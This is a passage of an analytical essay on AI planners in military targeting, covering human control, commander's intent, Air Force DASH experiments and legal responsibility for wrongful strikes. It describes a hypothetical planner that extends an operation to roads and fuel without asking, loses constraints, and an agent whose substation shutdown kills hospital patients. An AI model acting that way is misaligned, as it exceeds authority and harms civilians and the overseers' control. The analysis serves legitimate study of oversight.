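The objection Davidovic calls the most intuitive is that a human still makes the final decision. She replies that approving a strike on evidence the agent has selected is not judgment "in any substantive sense". Her reply is strong against a quick approval. It is weakest when an officer has fully and independently reviewed a single target, because the officer's own judgment then explains and justifies the strike, even though the agent found the target. It is much stronger against a plan with thousands of targets, because nobody can check a whole plan by looking at one target at a time.

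### Agents with fixed permissions

A commander could also limit what an agent can do. Davidovic anticipates this and argues that even if programmers write explicit rules about when to consult a human, the language model still has to interpret them. An instruction to ask before adding "sensitive" sites works only if the model can recognize which sites are sensitive.

But some limits don't depend on the model's interpretation. A separate, simple program can reject any list with more than 700 entries, block every target within 500 meters of the hospital, or keep tasks from reaching armed drones. The agent cannot reinterpret these limits if it has no access to the program. Davidovic herself recommends including some parts that no language model interprets, so she seems to accept that such limits have value.

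Fixed permissions work best for things that a simple program can count or measure. Such a program could enforce a maximum number of forecast deaths, but not "little civilian harm". If the agent produces the forecast, an error in it would defeat the limit. Fixed permissions also don't show whether the evidence against a particular man is sound. They can give humans real control over the size and reach of an operation, but they don't resolve most of Davidovic's objection to data fusion.

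### A veto and power over the plan

The officers could veto single strikes, but controlling a plan means being able to set its aims, limits and tempo. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* observes that people who work with intelligent systems can remain "in-the-loop" and legally liable while being unable to steer the system where they want it to go.

An officer could in theory change the character of the plan by vetoing enough strikes, such as those on every road junction, but dividing the review among officers makes this unlikely. If each of the twelve officers reviews 300 targets, perhaps no one sees enough of the forty junctions near the hospital to notice the pattern. An officer who does notice can delete only the junctions in his own share, and the planner may replace them with others. A veto also cannot add something the plan lacks, such as a limit on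 total deaths.

Humans can also control a plan without being able to veto each strike. Suppose a commander sends armed drones to a closed quarry where nine launch trucks are parked. He allows them to attack only those nine, at most three an hour, and only until dawn. He has set the aim, the limits and the tempo, but after launch nobody can stop a particular attack.

| | Larger coastal plan | Drones in the quarry |
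|---|---|---|
| Aim | The commander wrote it, and the planner extended it to roads and fuel | The commander set it |
| Limits | The planner copied one from an earlier operation and set none on total deaths | The commander set them |
| Tempo | The commander set the deadline, and the planner scheduled about 50 strikes an hour | The commander set it |
| Single strikes | An officer could reject each one | Nobody could stop one after launch |

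The drones are autonomous weapons and the coastal planner is not, yet the commander has more control over the quarry operation as a whole. That control does not make the quarry operation acceptable. If the crew of the seventh truck tries to surrender at three in the morning, a veto could save them, but the commander's careful limits could not. A veto is most useful when facts change late, while control over the plan determines how many people are in danger and for what purpose.

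An assessor should also ask whether the people with power over a plan knew they had it. The coastal commander had seen both forecasts, so he controlled the number of expected deaths even though he chose not to reduce it. He did not control the copied limit for each strike if nobody had told him it existed.

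## Delegating a commander's intent to an AI planner

In the quarry operation, the commander specified which trucks the drones could attack, how fast and until when. The coastal commander wrote one sentence and left the planner to work out what he meant. Officers have given one another orders that short for well over a century, so a short order is not in itself a mistake, but whether it is enough depends on who or what interprets it.

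### What a statement of intent leaves open

Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023), the approach began with the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who recognized that war had become too confused for detailed orders from the center. He advised commanders to give subordinates only the information they could not work out for themselves.

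A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which subordinates use when circumstances change. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, the US Army's version includes the broader purpose of the operation, the key tasks for the force as a whole, and the end state. Air Force commanders should also state constraints and how much risk their subordinates may take.

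The gaps in a commander's intent are deliberate. During the Second World War, distance and poor communications made it hard for General George Kenney to direct American air operations in the Southwest Pacific in detail. He assigned missions and areas to his task forces, and their commanders planned the rest. Those commanders could react to events that he would have learned about too late.

The coastal order, "stop the launches within three days, with little civilian harm", contains an end state, a deadline and a vague constraint, but not its purpose, which was presumably to let ships pass safely. An officer who knew that purpose might have asked whether the ships could wait offshore for a few days while crews hunted the launchers. An AI planner given only the goal of stopping launches has little basis for generating that option.

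### What a human subordinate brings

A human subordinate fills the gaps in an order partly from shared training and experience. An officer who has served under the coastal commander for two years may know that "little" refers to the whole operation, because she once saw him cancel a raid over the total number of deaths. Developers can imitate some of this background by training a model on doctrine and old orders. The coastal planner followed a precedent, its inherited limit of five deaths per strike, but did not check whether the reasons for that limit still applied.

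In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), the analyst Robert Bunker rated how well the principles of mission command fit machines. He ruled out mutual trust, accepted competence and risk acceptance, and gave mixed ratings to understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues, four researchers in Australia, revisit these ratings in *Meaningful human command* (2026). They agree that trust cannot be mutual, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but it cannot trust him back. They change the four mixed ratings to yes, on the condition that the machine's understanding is only functional and its initiative has fixed bounds. Their evidence is a fictional mission they wrote, so the new ratings describe what a good machine would do rather than what any existing one does.

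The rating for risk acceptance is also too generous. An AI planner can calculate that a plan has a 10 percent chance of failing, but it loses nothing if the plan fails. An officer who accepts a risk may lose his soldiers, his career or his life, which gives him a reason to consider it carefully.

Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. Programmers can make a planner reject certain requests, such as a strike on a working hospital, but an administrator can switch that rule off, whereas a superior cannot switch off a subordinate's conscience. Unlike a planner, an officer may also face trial for what he does, which gives him a personal reason to ask when an order is unclear.

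Human delegation often falls short of doctrine too. General Townsend, then in charge of U.S. Army training and doctrine, said many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. The U.S. Air Force concedes that its operations have been centralized for decades, although its doctrine favored decentralization. The fair comparison is therefore between an AI planner and real officers, who sometimes misread orders or wait to be told what to do.

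### How "stop the launches" becomes a goal

Planning software needs a measure for comparing plans. The intent "stop the launches" could become at least three different measures, and each leads to a different operation.

If the planner measures success by the number of launchers destroyed, it will favor strikes on launcher trucks, including those that have run out of missiles. If it uses the chance of no launches after the third day, the launch crews and anything that helps them, such as roads, fuel and phone masts, become possible targets. If it uses the number of missiles that hit ships, it may recommend escorts or a delay in sailing, and much less bombing.

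The coastal planner measured success by the chance of no launches. That is a reasonable reading of the commander's words, but it has no natural stopping point, because adding one more road or fuel station to the plan nearly always raises the chance a little. A human staff might have decided that a 70 percent chance was good enough for the first night and planned to reassess in the morning.

### How "little civilian harm" becomes a number

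The planner can represent the second half of the order as a fixed limit, as a preference to weigh against success, or not at all. Suppose it scores each plan as the chance of success, in percentage points, minus a penalty for each expected civilian death. The smaller plan has a 70 percent chance of success and 30 expected deaths, and the larger plan has a 90 percent chance and 180 expected deaths.

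| How the planner represents "little civilian harm" | Smaller plan | Larger plan | Plan it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5 deaths per strike | Allowed, scores 70 | Allowed, scores 90 | Larger |
| Limit of 40 deaths in total | Allowed, scores 70 | Not allowed | Smaller |
| Penalty of 0.1 points per death | 70 − 3 = 67 | 90 − 18 = 72 | Larger |
| Penalty of 0.2 points per death | 70 − 6 = 64 | 90 − 36 = 54 | Smaller |
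| Nothing | 70 | 90 | Larger |

The recommendation changes at a penalty of about 0.13 points per death. At that setting, one more percentage point in the chance of success offsets seven or eight deaths. Few commanders would sign an order that stated this trade-off, but any penalty implies one like it.

If a commander only limits expected deaths to 40, the planner will rate a plan with 39 expected deaths as highly as a plan with none, so it may choose a plan with deaths that it could easily avoid. The commander therefore needs to specify both a limit and a preference for staying well below it.

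The phrase about civilians can also disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. A subtask such as "find the roads that resupply the launchers" no longer mentions them. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents built on language models did well on short tasks but much worse on long ones, partly because they lost track of earlier information and their errors accumulated. Such an agent could lose a restriction that appears in the first sentence of a long planning job.

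A language model may not use an explicit formula, in which case nobody can look up the penalty. The commander can still ask for a back brief, in which a subordinate repeats the mission in his own words before starting. The coastal planner could have reported that it took "stop" to mean no launches after 72 hours and "little" to mean at most five deaths per strike, with no limit on the total. The commander could have read that in a minute and would probably have corrected the last part. The planner might still not work as it described, so someone has to compare the finished plan with the back brief.

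### Asking too rarely or too often

The coastal AI planner expanded an operation against launchers to include the district's roads and fuel without asking the commander. A careful human planner would have stopped to ask, because the commander had not clearly authorized that change.

A planner that asks about everything is not much better. If it had to ask the commander about every target within 200 meters of a home, and 900 of the 3,600 targets were that close, answering would take 60 hours at four minutes per question. The commander would soon be approving targets without reading the questions.

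Waiting for permission can also be deadly. In March 1994, French peacekeepers near the Bosnian town of Bihac came under heavy artillery fire. According to the U.S. Air Force, two NATO aircraft arrived within minutes of the call for help, but the UN representative who had to authorize an attack spent several hours seeking a political solution. Many French soldiers were injured in the meantime, and NATO canceled the mission.

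The commander should decide only the questions that no one else can answer. An analyst can determine from evidence whether a truck is a launcher, but the commander must decide whether to begin bombing roads that civilians need, because that is a choice about the operation's purpose.

### The Air Force's experiments with AI-made plans

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test how well software makes plans. It held three in 2025. The first, in April, covered tools that help operators work out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*.

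That summer, DASH 2 focused on choosing a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six companies and one military team watched crews work without AI, then built tools for them within two weeks. In the final demonstrations, the organizers compared crews with and without the tools. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

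That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than a crew can read. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the tools also ranked the solutions by the situation and the commander's intent. A crew would look at the first few, so how the software interpreted that intent would largely determine which solutions the crew considered.

A Space Force general involved in the series was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but that the software's options were not always viable. He gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a target in cloudy weather. The U.S. Department of War mentions one case in which 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and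 estimates that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, a list of 6,000 solutions would contain 1,800 invalid ones.

DASH 3, in September 2025, came closest to what the coastal planner does. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain and tools from seven teams had to produce whole courses of action for problems that included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that the software took less than a minute and people typically took about 19 minutes. It also reports that 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of people's.

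The second comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance, and Henley gives no figures for the other tools or for the best human crew. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them.

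It's also unclear what "viable" meant. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense, but neither account names the graders, defines the term or explains whether the graders knew which plans came from software. The general's example of the infrared weapon suggests that a viable plan is one that could physically work. In its request for proposals, posted on the tender site BidNet Direct, the Air Force said it wanted to measure missed opportunities for a decision, speed, accuracy, the operator's confidence and the software's technical needs. The request does not mention civilian harm or the law. The larger coastal plan could have scored well on all of these measures, because cutting the roads would probably have helped stop the launches.

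DASH 3 is good evidence that software can quickly draw up workable short-term plans when people have prepared the data well. The documents included a statement of intent, but the published results don't show how many plans followed it, so they are weak evidence about whether software can carry out a commander's intent. Producing courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in making an executable plan. If software got each step right 97 percent of the time, the errors were independent, and people caught none of them along the way, about 67 percent of complete plans would be free of errors.

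The Air Force ran a larger follow-up in May 2026. Ohlund said that early trends again showed much faster decisions, but that the analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). He told SIGNAL Media that the work should help leaders decide where to limit the machine's role in ethical and moral decisions.

Tests of language-model agents in military planning could measure more than this. Braga and colleagues, at a Brazilian aeronautics institute, propose agents that would suggest courses of action to all three of Brazil's armed forces, with a human approving anything that affects weapons. They have not built the system, but they describe how they would test it in a simulated exercise. They would compare its recommendations with experts' plans, measure how often people overrule it and how long approval takes, and check whether it drifts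 from its assigned task. The drift check is the most useful of these for judging delegation. But they use "safety" to mean resistance to hostile instructions and to drift, so their test would not measure civilian harm either.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues argue that people should ask for meaningful human command instead of meaningful human control. In their version, a machine acts by itself within a commander's intent, as a subordinate officer would. This goes beyond the advance directives in the 2023 paper with the same name. They give three main reasons for preferring command. An enemy can jam the radio link that constant supervision needs. Supervision also sacrifices the speed that makes the machine useful. And armed forces already assign responsibility through command rather than direct control of a weapon.

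A fictional mission shows how a commander would delegate intent to an AI planner. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defenses keep helicopters away, so the commander sends him to a field hospital in a robotic vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one. He tells it to favor concealment over speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the best way around adds 7 percent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour at once. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and the soldier reaches surgery.

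This commander does much more than the one in the coastal operation. He states priorities, compares options and sets a point at which the machine must report, and the vehicle repeats the mission back to him. The coastal order falls far short of this standard, which counts in the idea's favor.

The story is less reassuring about limits, because the 5 percent limit stopped applying as soon as the radio failed. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative. For an evacuation they are probably right, since waiting beside a fallen tree could have killed the soldier. But in an attack, waiting usually spares people, at least for a while, and a commander cannot undo a strike afterward. A planner for attacks should therefore wait when it reaches a limit and cannot contact the commander.

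The order was also ambiguous. "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean that the vehicle must wait for an answer, or only that it must send a message. A human driver would probably have known which was meant, or asked before leaving.

The larger problem is that meaningful human command assumes, without showing, that a machine will interpret a commander's intent as he meant it. The coastal planner did not, and intent can't limit a machine that misinterprets it. Like fixed permissions, intent and limits also leave Davidovic's worry about the evidence unanswered. Meaningful human command describes well what a commander should do himself, but it can only supplement checks on targets, not replace them.

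### An order that a planner can follow

Moltke's advice to leave out whatever subordinates can work out for themselves does not suit a planner. The commander can leave it to find routes, match weapons to targets and work out timings, since others can check the results. He should not leave it to decide what the operation is for or how many people it may kill. A usable order for the coastal operation would follow Baum and colleagues in setting purposes and limits in advance, and would have four parts:

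1. The aim, with its purpose and an end: make it safe for ships to pass by preventing launches within three days. If 24 hours go by without a launch, stop and report.
2. Prohibited effects: do not cut the last open road to the hospital or isolate the district from food and water, by any combination of strikes.
3. Spending limits on force: at most 700 strikes and 40 civilian deaths in total, and as far below both as the aim allows.
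4. Events that return the decision to the commander: a new type of target, half of either limit used up, no plan that meets the limits, or a sign that the launch crews have moved to another district.

The second part names effects because a ban on striking the hospital itself would not protect the roads that lead there.

The running total should use the latest estimate of actual deaths, not the forecast. Suppose the limit is 40 and the planner expects 12 deaths on the first night, but drone images the next morning suggest 25. Then 15 remain under the limit, not 28. The 25 deaths are also more than half the limit, so the decision goes back to the commander, who should also ask why the forecast was so far off. Nobody is required to use the remainder.

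The order must also stay within the commander's authority. Edwards (2026) reports in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* that the Air Force's air battle managers lack the authority to order space or cyber effects, although the service tests planning software on problems that span those domains. A planner with access to such effects could produce a plan that the commander has no power to approve.

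The U.S. Air Force warns in its doctrine that rigid red lines on risk, like those in this form of order, may keep a trusted subordinate from reacting to changing circumstances. An officer earns that trust, and wider limits, by showing good judgment over years. A planner could be given somewhat wider limits if tests show that it follows the commander's intent. Until then, the commander has to accept some loss of flexibility. On the second night, for example, the planner might find a launcher that is about to fire just as the limit on deaths runs out, and a ship could be hit while the planner waits for an answer. The commander can reduce that danger by naming a deputy who may decide while he sleeps.

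## Assigning responsibility to the commander

A careful order limits what a planner may do, but someone still has to answer for any wrongful deaths. Suppose that on the second night of the coastal operation, a missile destroys a house that the planner had listed as a missile store. An officer had approved the strike. The house held no missiles, and the strike killed the six people who lived there.

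Criminal law can punish a commander for ordering the attack himself or for failing to prevent or punish a crime by his subordinates, which is called command responsibility. Command responsibility fits an AI planner badly, though many lawyers have turned to it when writing about autonomous weapons.

### The elements of command responsibility

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, defines command responsibility in Article 28. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I contain an older version. The doctrine works well when a person commits the crime. Suppose the reviewing officer knew that the building was a home and approved it anyway, because the commander wanted 1,200 strikes by morning. A prosecutor would then have to prove four things against the commander:

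1. He was the officer's superior and had effective control, meaning that he was able to prevent or punish such crimes or report them to the authorities. He could have removed the officer from the review team, so he had it.
2. The officer committed a crime. Deliberately having a civilian home attacked is one.
3. The commander knew about the crime or had a duty to know. Under Article 28 it is enough that he "should have known".
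4. He failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within his power, either to prevent the crime or to have it investigated and punished afterwards.

The two treaties differ on the third element. The protocol, in the ICRC's *Article 86* (1977), covers superiors who knew or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing a breach. If a deputy had sent a warning that the commander never opened, both treaties would probably cover the commander. If he had no warning and never asked how his officers were meeting the target of 1,200 strikes, the Rome Statute covers him more clearly than the protocol does.

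Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior who fails to keep himself informed can be liable, but the ICRC's guidance explains that this is not strict liability. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which covers crimes that happen "as a result of" poor control, applies only if better control could have prevented the crime. The judges who heard the appeal of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2018 were divided on this point.

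### Why a planner is not a subordinate

If the officer honestly believed the planner's list, nobody below the commander meant to attack a home. A prosecutor who wants to use command responsibility would then have to treat the planner as the subordinate.

Some lawyers accept a similar step for autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) compares a human's control over such a weapon to a commander's control over soldiers. A commander can replace the weapon, withdraw it, or limit its targets, area and time. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon they have, and nobody treats the others as subordinates. Judges look for signs of effective control such as the power to promote and discipline, which makes sense only for people. Commanders also assume that the soldiers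 they train have common sense and a basic morality, and can threaten to punish them where training fails.

The law is not completely settled. The 2023 paper *Meaningful human command* mentions an analysis of treaty language that found no conclusive answer about the command of autonomous systems. But an AI planner looks even less like a soldier than an autonomous weapon does, because the planner in the coastal operation wrote tasks for human crews. Sparrow and the philosopher Adam Henschke have called this arrangement "minotaur warfighting", with the machine as the head and people as the body.

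Even if a court accepted the AI planner as a subordinate, it could hold the commander responsible only if a subordinate had committed a crime. Spadaro argues that the subordinate must be punishable for a crime with all its elements, including the mental one, and a machine cannot meet that requirement. The officer who believed the list would not have committed the crime either, because under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defense if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires.

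Spadaro still finds the doctrine useful as a guide to what commanders must do beforehand. *Bad, mad, and cooked*, a 2022 paper on moral responsibility in human-AI military teams, cites a similar proposal to define meaningful human control as the control commanders need to prevent violations by their forces. For the coastal commander, this would include knowing how often the planner was wrong and being able to stop it.

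### The commander's own crime

A prosecutor can also charge the commander for what he did himself. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers anyone who orders a crime, or who commits it through another person, even if that person is not criminally responsible. A court can therefore convict him even if the officer and the crew are innocent.

It is difficult to prove what the commander had in mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), this excludes recklessness, the unjustified taking of a known risk. Under Additional Protocol I, by contrast, it is a crime to "wilfully" attack civilians, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted that word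 to include recklessness.

The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarizes an article by the lawyer Marta Bo, who thinks even the lower standard would fail in most cases where humans and machines work together. The machine changes what people perceive and understand, so they may not recognize the risk they are taking.

The UN mission on the Minab strike found that the US had acted recklessly. That finding would fit the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading better than Article 30. The International Criminal Court is unlikely to test the difference, since neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

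A commander might also do wrong by failing to act. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a weapon programmed to attack a tank that instead attacks a bus full of civilians, and asks whether people who fail to stop it commit a crime. The answer depends partly on how a treaty defines the crime. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the Rome Statute punishes the conduct of directing an unlawful attack, while the protocol requires death or serious injury. Courts can more easily convict someone for an omission when the crime is causing a result. This matters less with human crews, because officers have to keep approving strikes and the commander's order remains in force.

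### Staff, developers and the state

The officer who approved the house as a target has a defense if he honestly believed that it held missiles. The crew can argue that it was following an order, but under Article 33 this defense works only if the crew had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. A set of coordinates reveals almost nothing about the target, so the crew's defense would probably succeed.

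Developers are hard to convict because Article 25 requires that a person who assists a crime do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a company that wants to sell software has a different purpose. *War Torts*, a legal article on accountability for autonomous weapons, concludes that programmers, designers and manufacturers are directly liable only if they willfully contributed to the crime. A developer who hid the planner's error rate to win a contract might therefore escape a war crimes charge, though national law might punish the deception.

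The state is easier to hold responsible than the commander because nobody has to prove a guilty mind. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". Using an AI planner does not change this. According to Blanchard and Bruun, states agree that legal responsibility cannot pass from humans to a machine. There must still have been a violation, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is one.

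### Three versions of the strike on the house

The result depends mostly on what the commander knew about the planner.

In one version, the commander knew that the system made many mistakes because he had read a test report before choosing the larger plan. The report gave the same error rates as the earlier review example, so he could expect his officers to approve 3,492 targets, 252 of them wrong. He was practically certain that crews would strike some wrong targets, but any particular approved target had only about a 7 percent chance of being wrong.

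A prosecutor could argue that wrongful strikes were bound to happen in the ordinary course of events, so the commander had the knowledge that Article 30 requires. The commander's lawyer would answer that he did not know that this house was a home. The prosecutor's argument would also make a war criminal of the commander of nearly every large bombing campaign, because even an excellent planner that erred once in 200 nominations would list 18 wrong targets out of 3,600. Recklessness is a better standard, because it depends on whether the commander had good reason to take the risk. He is probably guilty under that standard, since he could have chosen the smaller plan, with about 12 wrong approvals, or waited forty minutes for a third plan.

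In another version, the same report was in the staff's files, but the commander never asked how accurate the planner was. He did not know of the risk, so he lacked the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires for a crime. Recklessness usually requires awareness of the risk too. Lawyers disagree about a commander who suspects a problem and deliberately avoids finding out. Some legal systems treat him as if he knew.

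The "should have known" standard applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, even though it seems to fit this commander's conduct. The dispute about whether a machine can be a subordinate therefore matters most in his case. If a court followed Buchan and Tsagourias and also accepted that a planner can commit the underlying crime, it could convict him for not asking, but on Spadaro's view it could not. Even then, he has probably breached his duty under Article 57 to take feasible precautions, so the state would be responsible for the deaths. His own army could also discipline him or remove him from command.

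In the last version, the commander did everything right. An independent team had tested the planner on recent data from similar districts and found one wrong nomination in 200. He chose the smaller plan, which gave officers 36 minutes per target. Then a fault that nobody had seen before attached satellite images of one valley to coordinates in another. The officer opened the file and saw missile crates, but the coordinates were those of the house. No theory of criminal law holds anyone responsible here, but that is true only until someone discovers the fault. If drone video shows the next morning that the building was a home, and the commander lets other strikes based on the same images go ahead, he knowingly risks repeating the error.

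| | Knew of the high error rate | Could have known but did not ask | Sound tests, unforeseeable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own crime, Article 30 standard | Disputed, because he knew the rate but not the house | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Own crime, if recklessness is enough | Probably guilty | Disputed if he avoided finding out, otherwise not guilty | Not guilty |
| Command responsibility, planner not a subordinate | Not guilty unless a person under him committed a crime | Not guilty unless a person under him committed a crime | Not guilty |
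| Command responsibility, planner as a subordinate that can commit crimes | Probably guilty | Probably guilty under "should have known" | Not guilty |
| State responsibility | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Moral blame | Yes, for accepting the risk | Yes, for not asking | None |

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when someone should answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions for blame. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* traces the idea to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who described it in 2004. Matthias was concerned with machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee, and that neither the maker nor the user of such a machine can fully foresee what it will do. If so, society must either give up these machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

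Sparrow applied this to weapons in 2007, in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon really makes its own choices, its programmers are not responsible for choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because his orders did not determine those choices.
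4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

The third step is weaker for an AI planner. The coastal commander saw two plans with their forecasts and chose one, and an officer could have refused the house. But a gap in responsibility can still open when a human acts on the planner's advice. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, writes that if a person relies on an algorithm, there may be no human with the guilty mind that the crime requires.

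The legal gap in responsibility is wider than the moral one. The commander who never asked about errors deserves blame for the six deaths, but there may be no criminal charge that fits. A legislature could close that gap by making such negligence a crime. In the version where the failure was unforeseeable, no new law could identify a guilty person, because nobody did anything wrong.

### Accepting the risk

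One reply to Sparrow is that commanders know machines can fail and accept that risk when they use them. Artillery officers already do this, since shells sometimes land in the wrong place. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens went further and proposed "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing would agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon did, as a condition of holding office.

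This reply is convincing for the commander who read the test report, because he accepted a risk he understood. It is less convincing for a failure nobody could have foreseen. By signing such an agreement, a commander can take on a duty to explain the deaths to the families, to see that they are compensated, or to resign. But signing can't make him guilty of something that was not his fault, and an army that punished him for it would be making him a scapegoat. An open-ended agreement could also protect his superiors, who chose the software and the deadline.

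### Sharing the blame

Others reply that blame can be shared. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative*, Bo (2025) argues that targeting errors usually come from a series of linked mistakes by people and machines, so courts should look at the whole system. Humans have some control at several points, since programmers set the basic parameters, workers label the training data, and officers act on the output.

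Responsibility for many real errors is probably shared. If the house was on the list because of the six-year-old census, a rushed review and a test report that nobody passed on, at least three people bear some responsibility, even if none of them caused the deaths alone (the problem of many hands). But investigators need to be able to identify them, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that AI used early in the targeting cycle can make it harder to trace how a decision to use force came about. And if everyone acted reasonably, dividing up responsibility still leaves nobody at fault.

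### Tolerating a gap

The remaining reply is that a responsibility gap may be tolerable. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, whom Bo is answering, points out that a soldier who attacks civilians by honest mistake does not commit a war crime either. He thinks a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that exists with human soldiers.

Even a larger responsibility gap might be worth accepting if fewer people die. Suppose a human staff would cause 40 wrongful deaths in an operation, with nobody to blame for 20 of them, while an AI planner would cause 30, with nobody to blame for 25. Using the planner widens the gap by five deaths but saves ten people. It is hard to justify letting those ten die so that there is someone to punish.

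Bo objects that the existing gap is not inevitable and that armies should try to narrow it. She also doubts that anyone can make the comparison cleanly, because people and machines now produce errors together. Further, if commanders learn that nobody will have to answer for a planner's mistakes, they have less reason to pay for tests, and deaths may rise again. Heller's reply is therefore strongest when an army still investigates every mistake and can show that harm has fallen. It does not help the coastal commander who chose the larger plan, because that plan was expected to kill six times as many civilians as the alternative.

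Compensation can meet part of the victims' claim without settling who was at fault. A war tort would make a state pay for serious harm of this kind even when no individual is guilty of a crime. The surviving relatives of the family in the house would then receive money and perhaps an official account of what happened, but not a conviction.

### Answering for thousands of strikes

By accepting the larger plan, the commander set 3,600 attacks in motion, subject to his officers' approval. He has to be able to explain why the operation included strikes like the one on the house. He is not automatically guilty of every strike that went wrong, because a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular attack was unlawful and prove his state of mind about it. Although the size of the plan makes it easier to show he knew some strikes would go wrong, it also makes it harder to show he knew about any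 particular one.

It can also be hard to prove that the commander's choice caused the strike on the house. If the house was only in the larger plan, choosing the smaller one would have spared it. If it was in both, his choice mattered only if slower reviewers would have caught the mistake. At the illustrative rates used earlier, 70 of every 100 wrong targets pass the fast review and 20 pass the slow one. If slow reviewers catch everything that fast ones catch, they would also have caught 50 of the 70 that passed the fast review, or about 71 percent. That might be enough for a compensation claim decided on what was more likely than not, but it would not be proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

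The Rome Statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the "overall" military advantage. The commander's lawyer could cite that word to weigh the whole plan's success against the deaths in one house. A court that accepted this argument should also count the deaths from the whole plan, as under Article 57.

The commander remains partly responsible after delegating the approvals. As with the road junction, the officer is responsible for approving this target, and the commander is responsible for the scale of the plan and the six minutes it left for each review.

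People above the commander can also be held responsible. If a defense minister had read the test report and ordered the larger plan anyway, a prosecutor could treat the minister as having ordered the attacks. If he had only heard rumors of crimes by the reviewing officers, he would be harder to convict than a general, because Article 28 requires proof that a civilian superior who does not act as a military commander knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

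## Judging cyber and electronic operations that lead to deaths

A cyber or electronic operation can kill people who were nowhere near its target, whereas the missile in the coastal operation killed six people in a house that was on a target list. Suppose an air force plans fifty night raids on an enemy city, and the commander tells an AI agent to keep the city's air defense radars disabled during each raid. The agent finds that the radars draw power from a substation it can reach through the electricity company's network, and an officer approves its proposal to switch the substation off for six hours. Three hospitals depend on the same substation, and when one of their generators fails to start, four patients on ventilators die.

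Nobody nominated those patients as targets, and no weapon engaged them. Their deaths are a downstream effect, meaning harm that follows indirectly from an operation. The rules on autonomous weapons give an assessor little help here, because the Pentagon's directive excludes cyber capabilities and the UN definition concerns systems that engage a target. But the agent put the patients in danger by choosing this substation over other ways to blind the radars.

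### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

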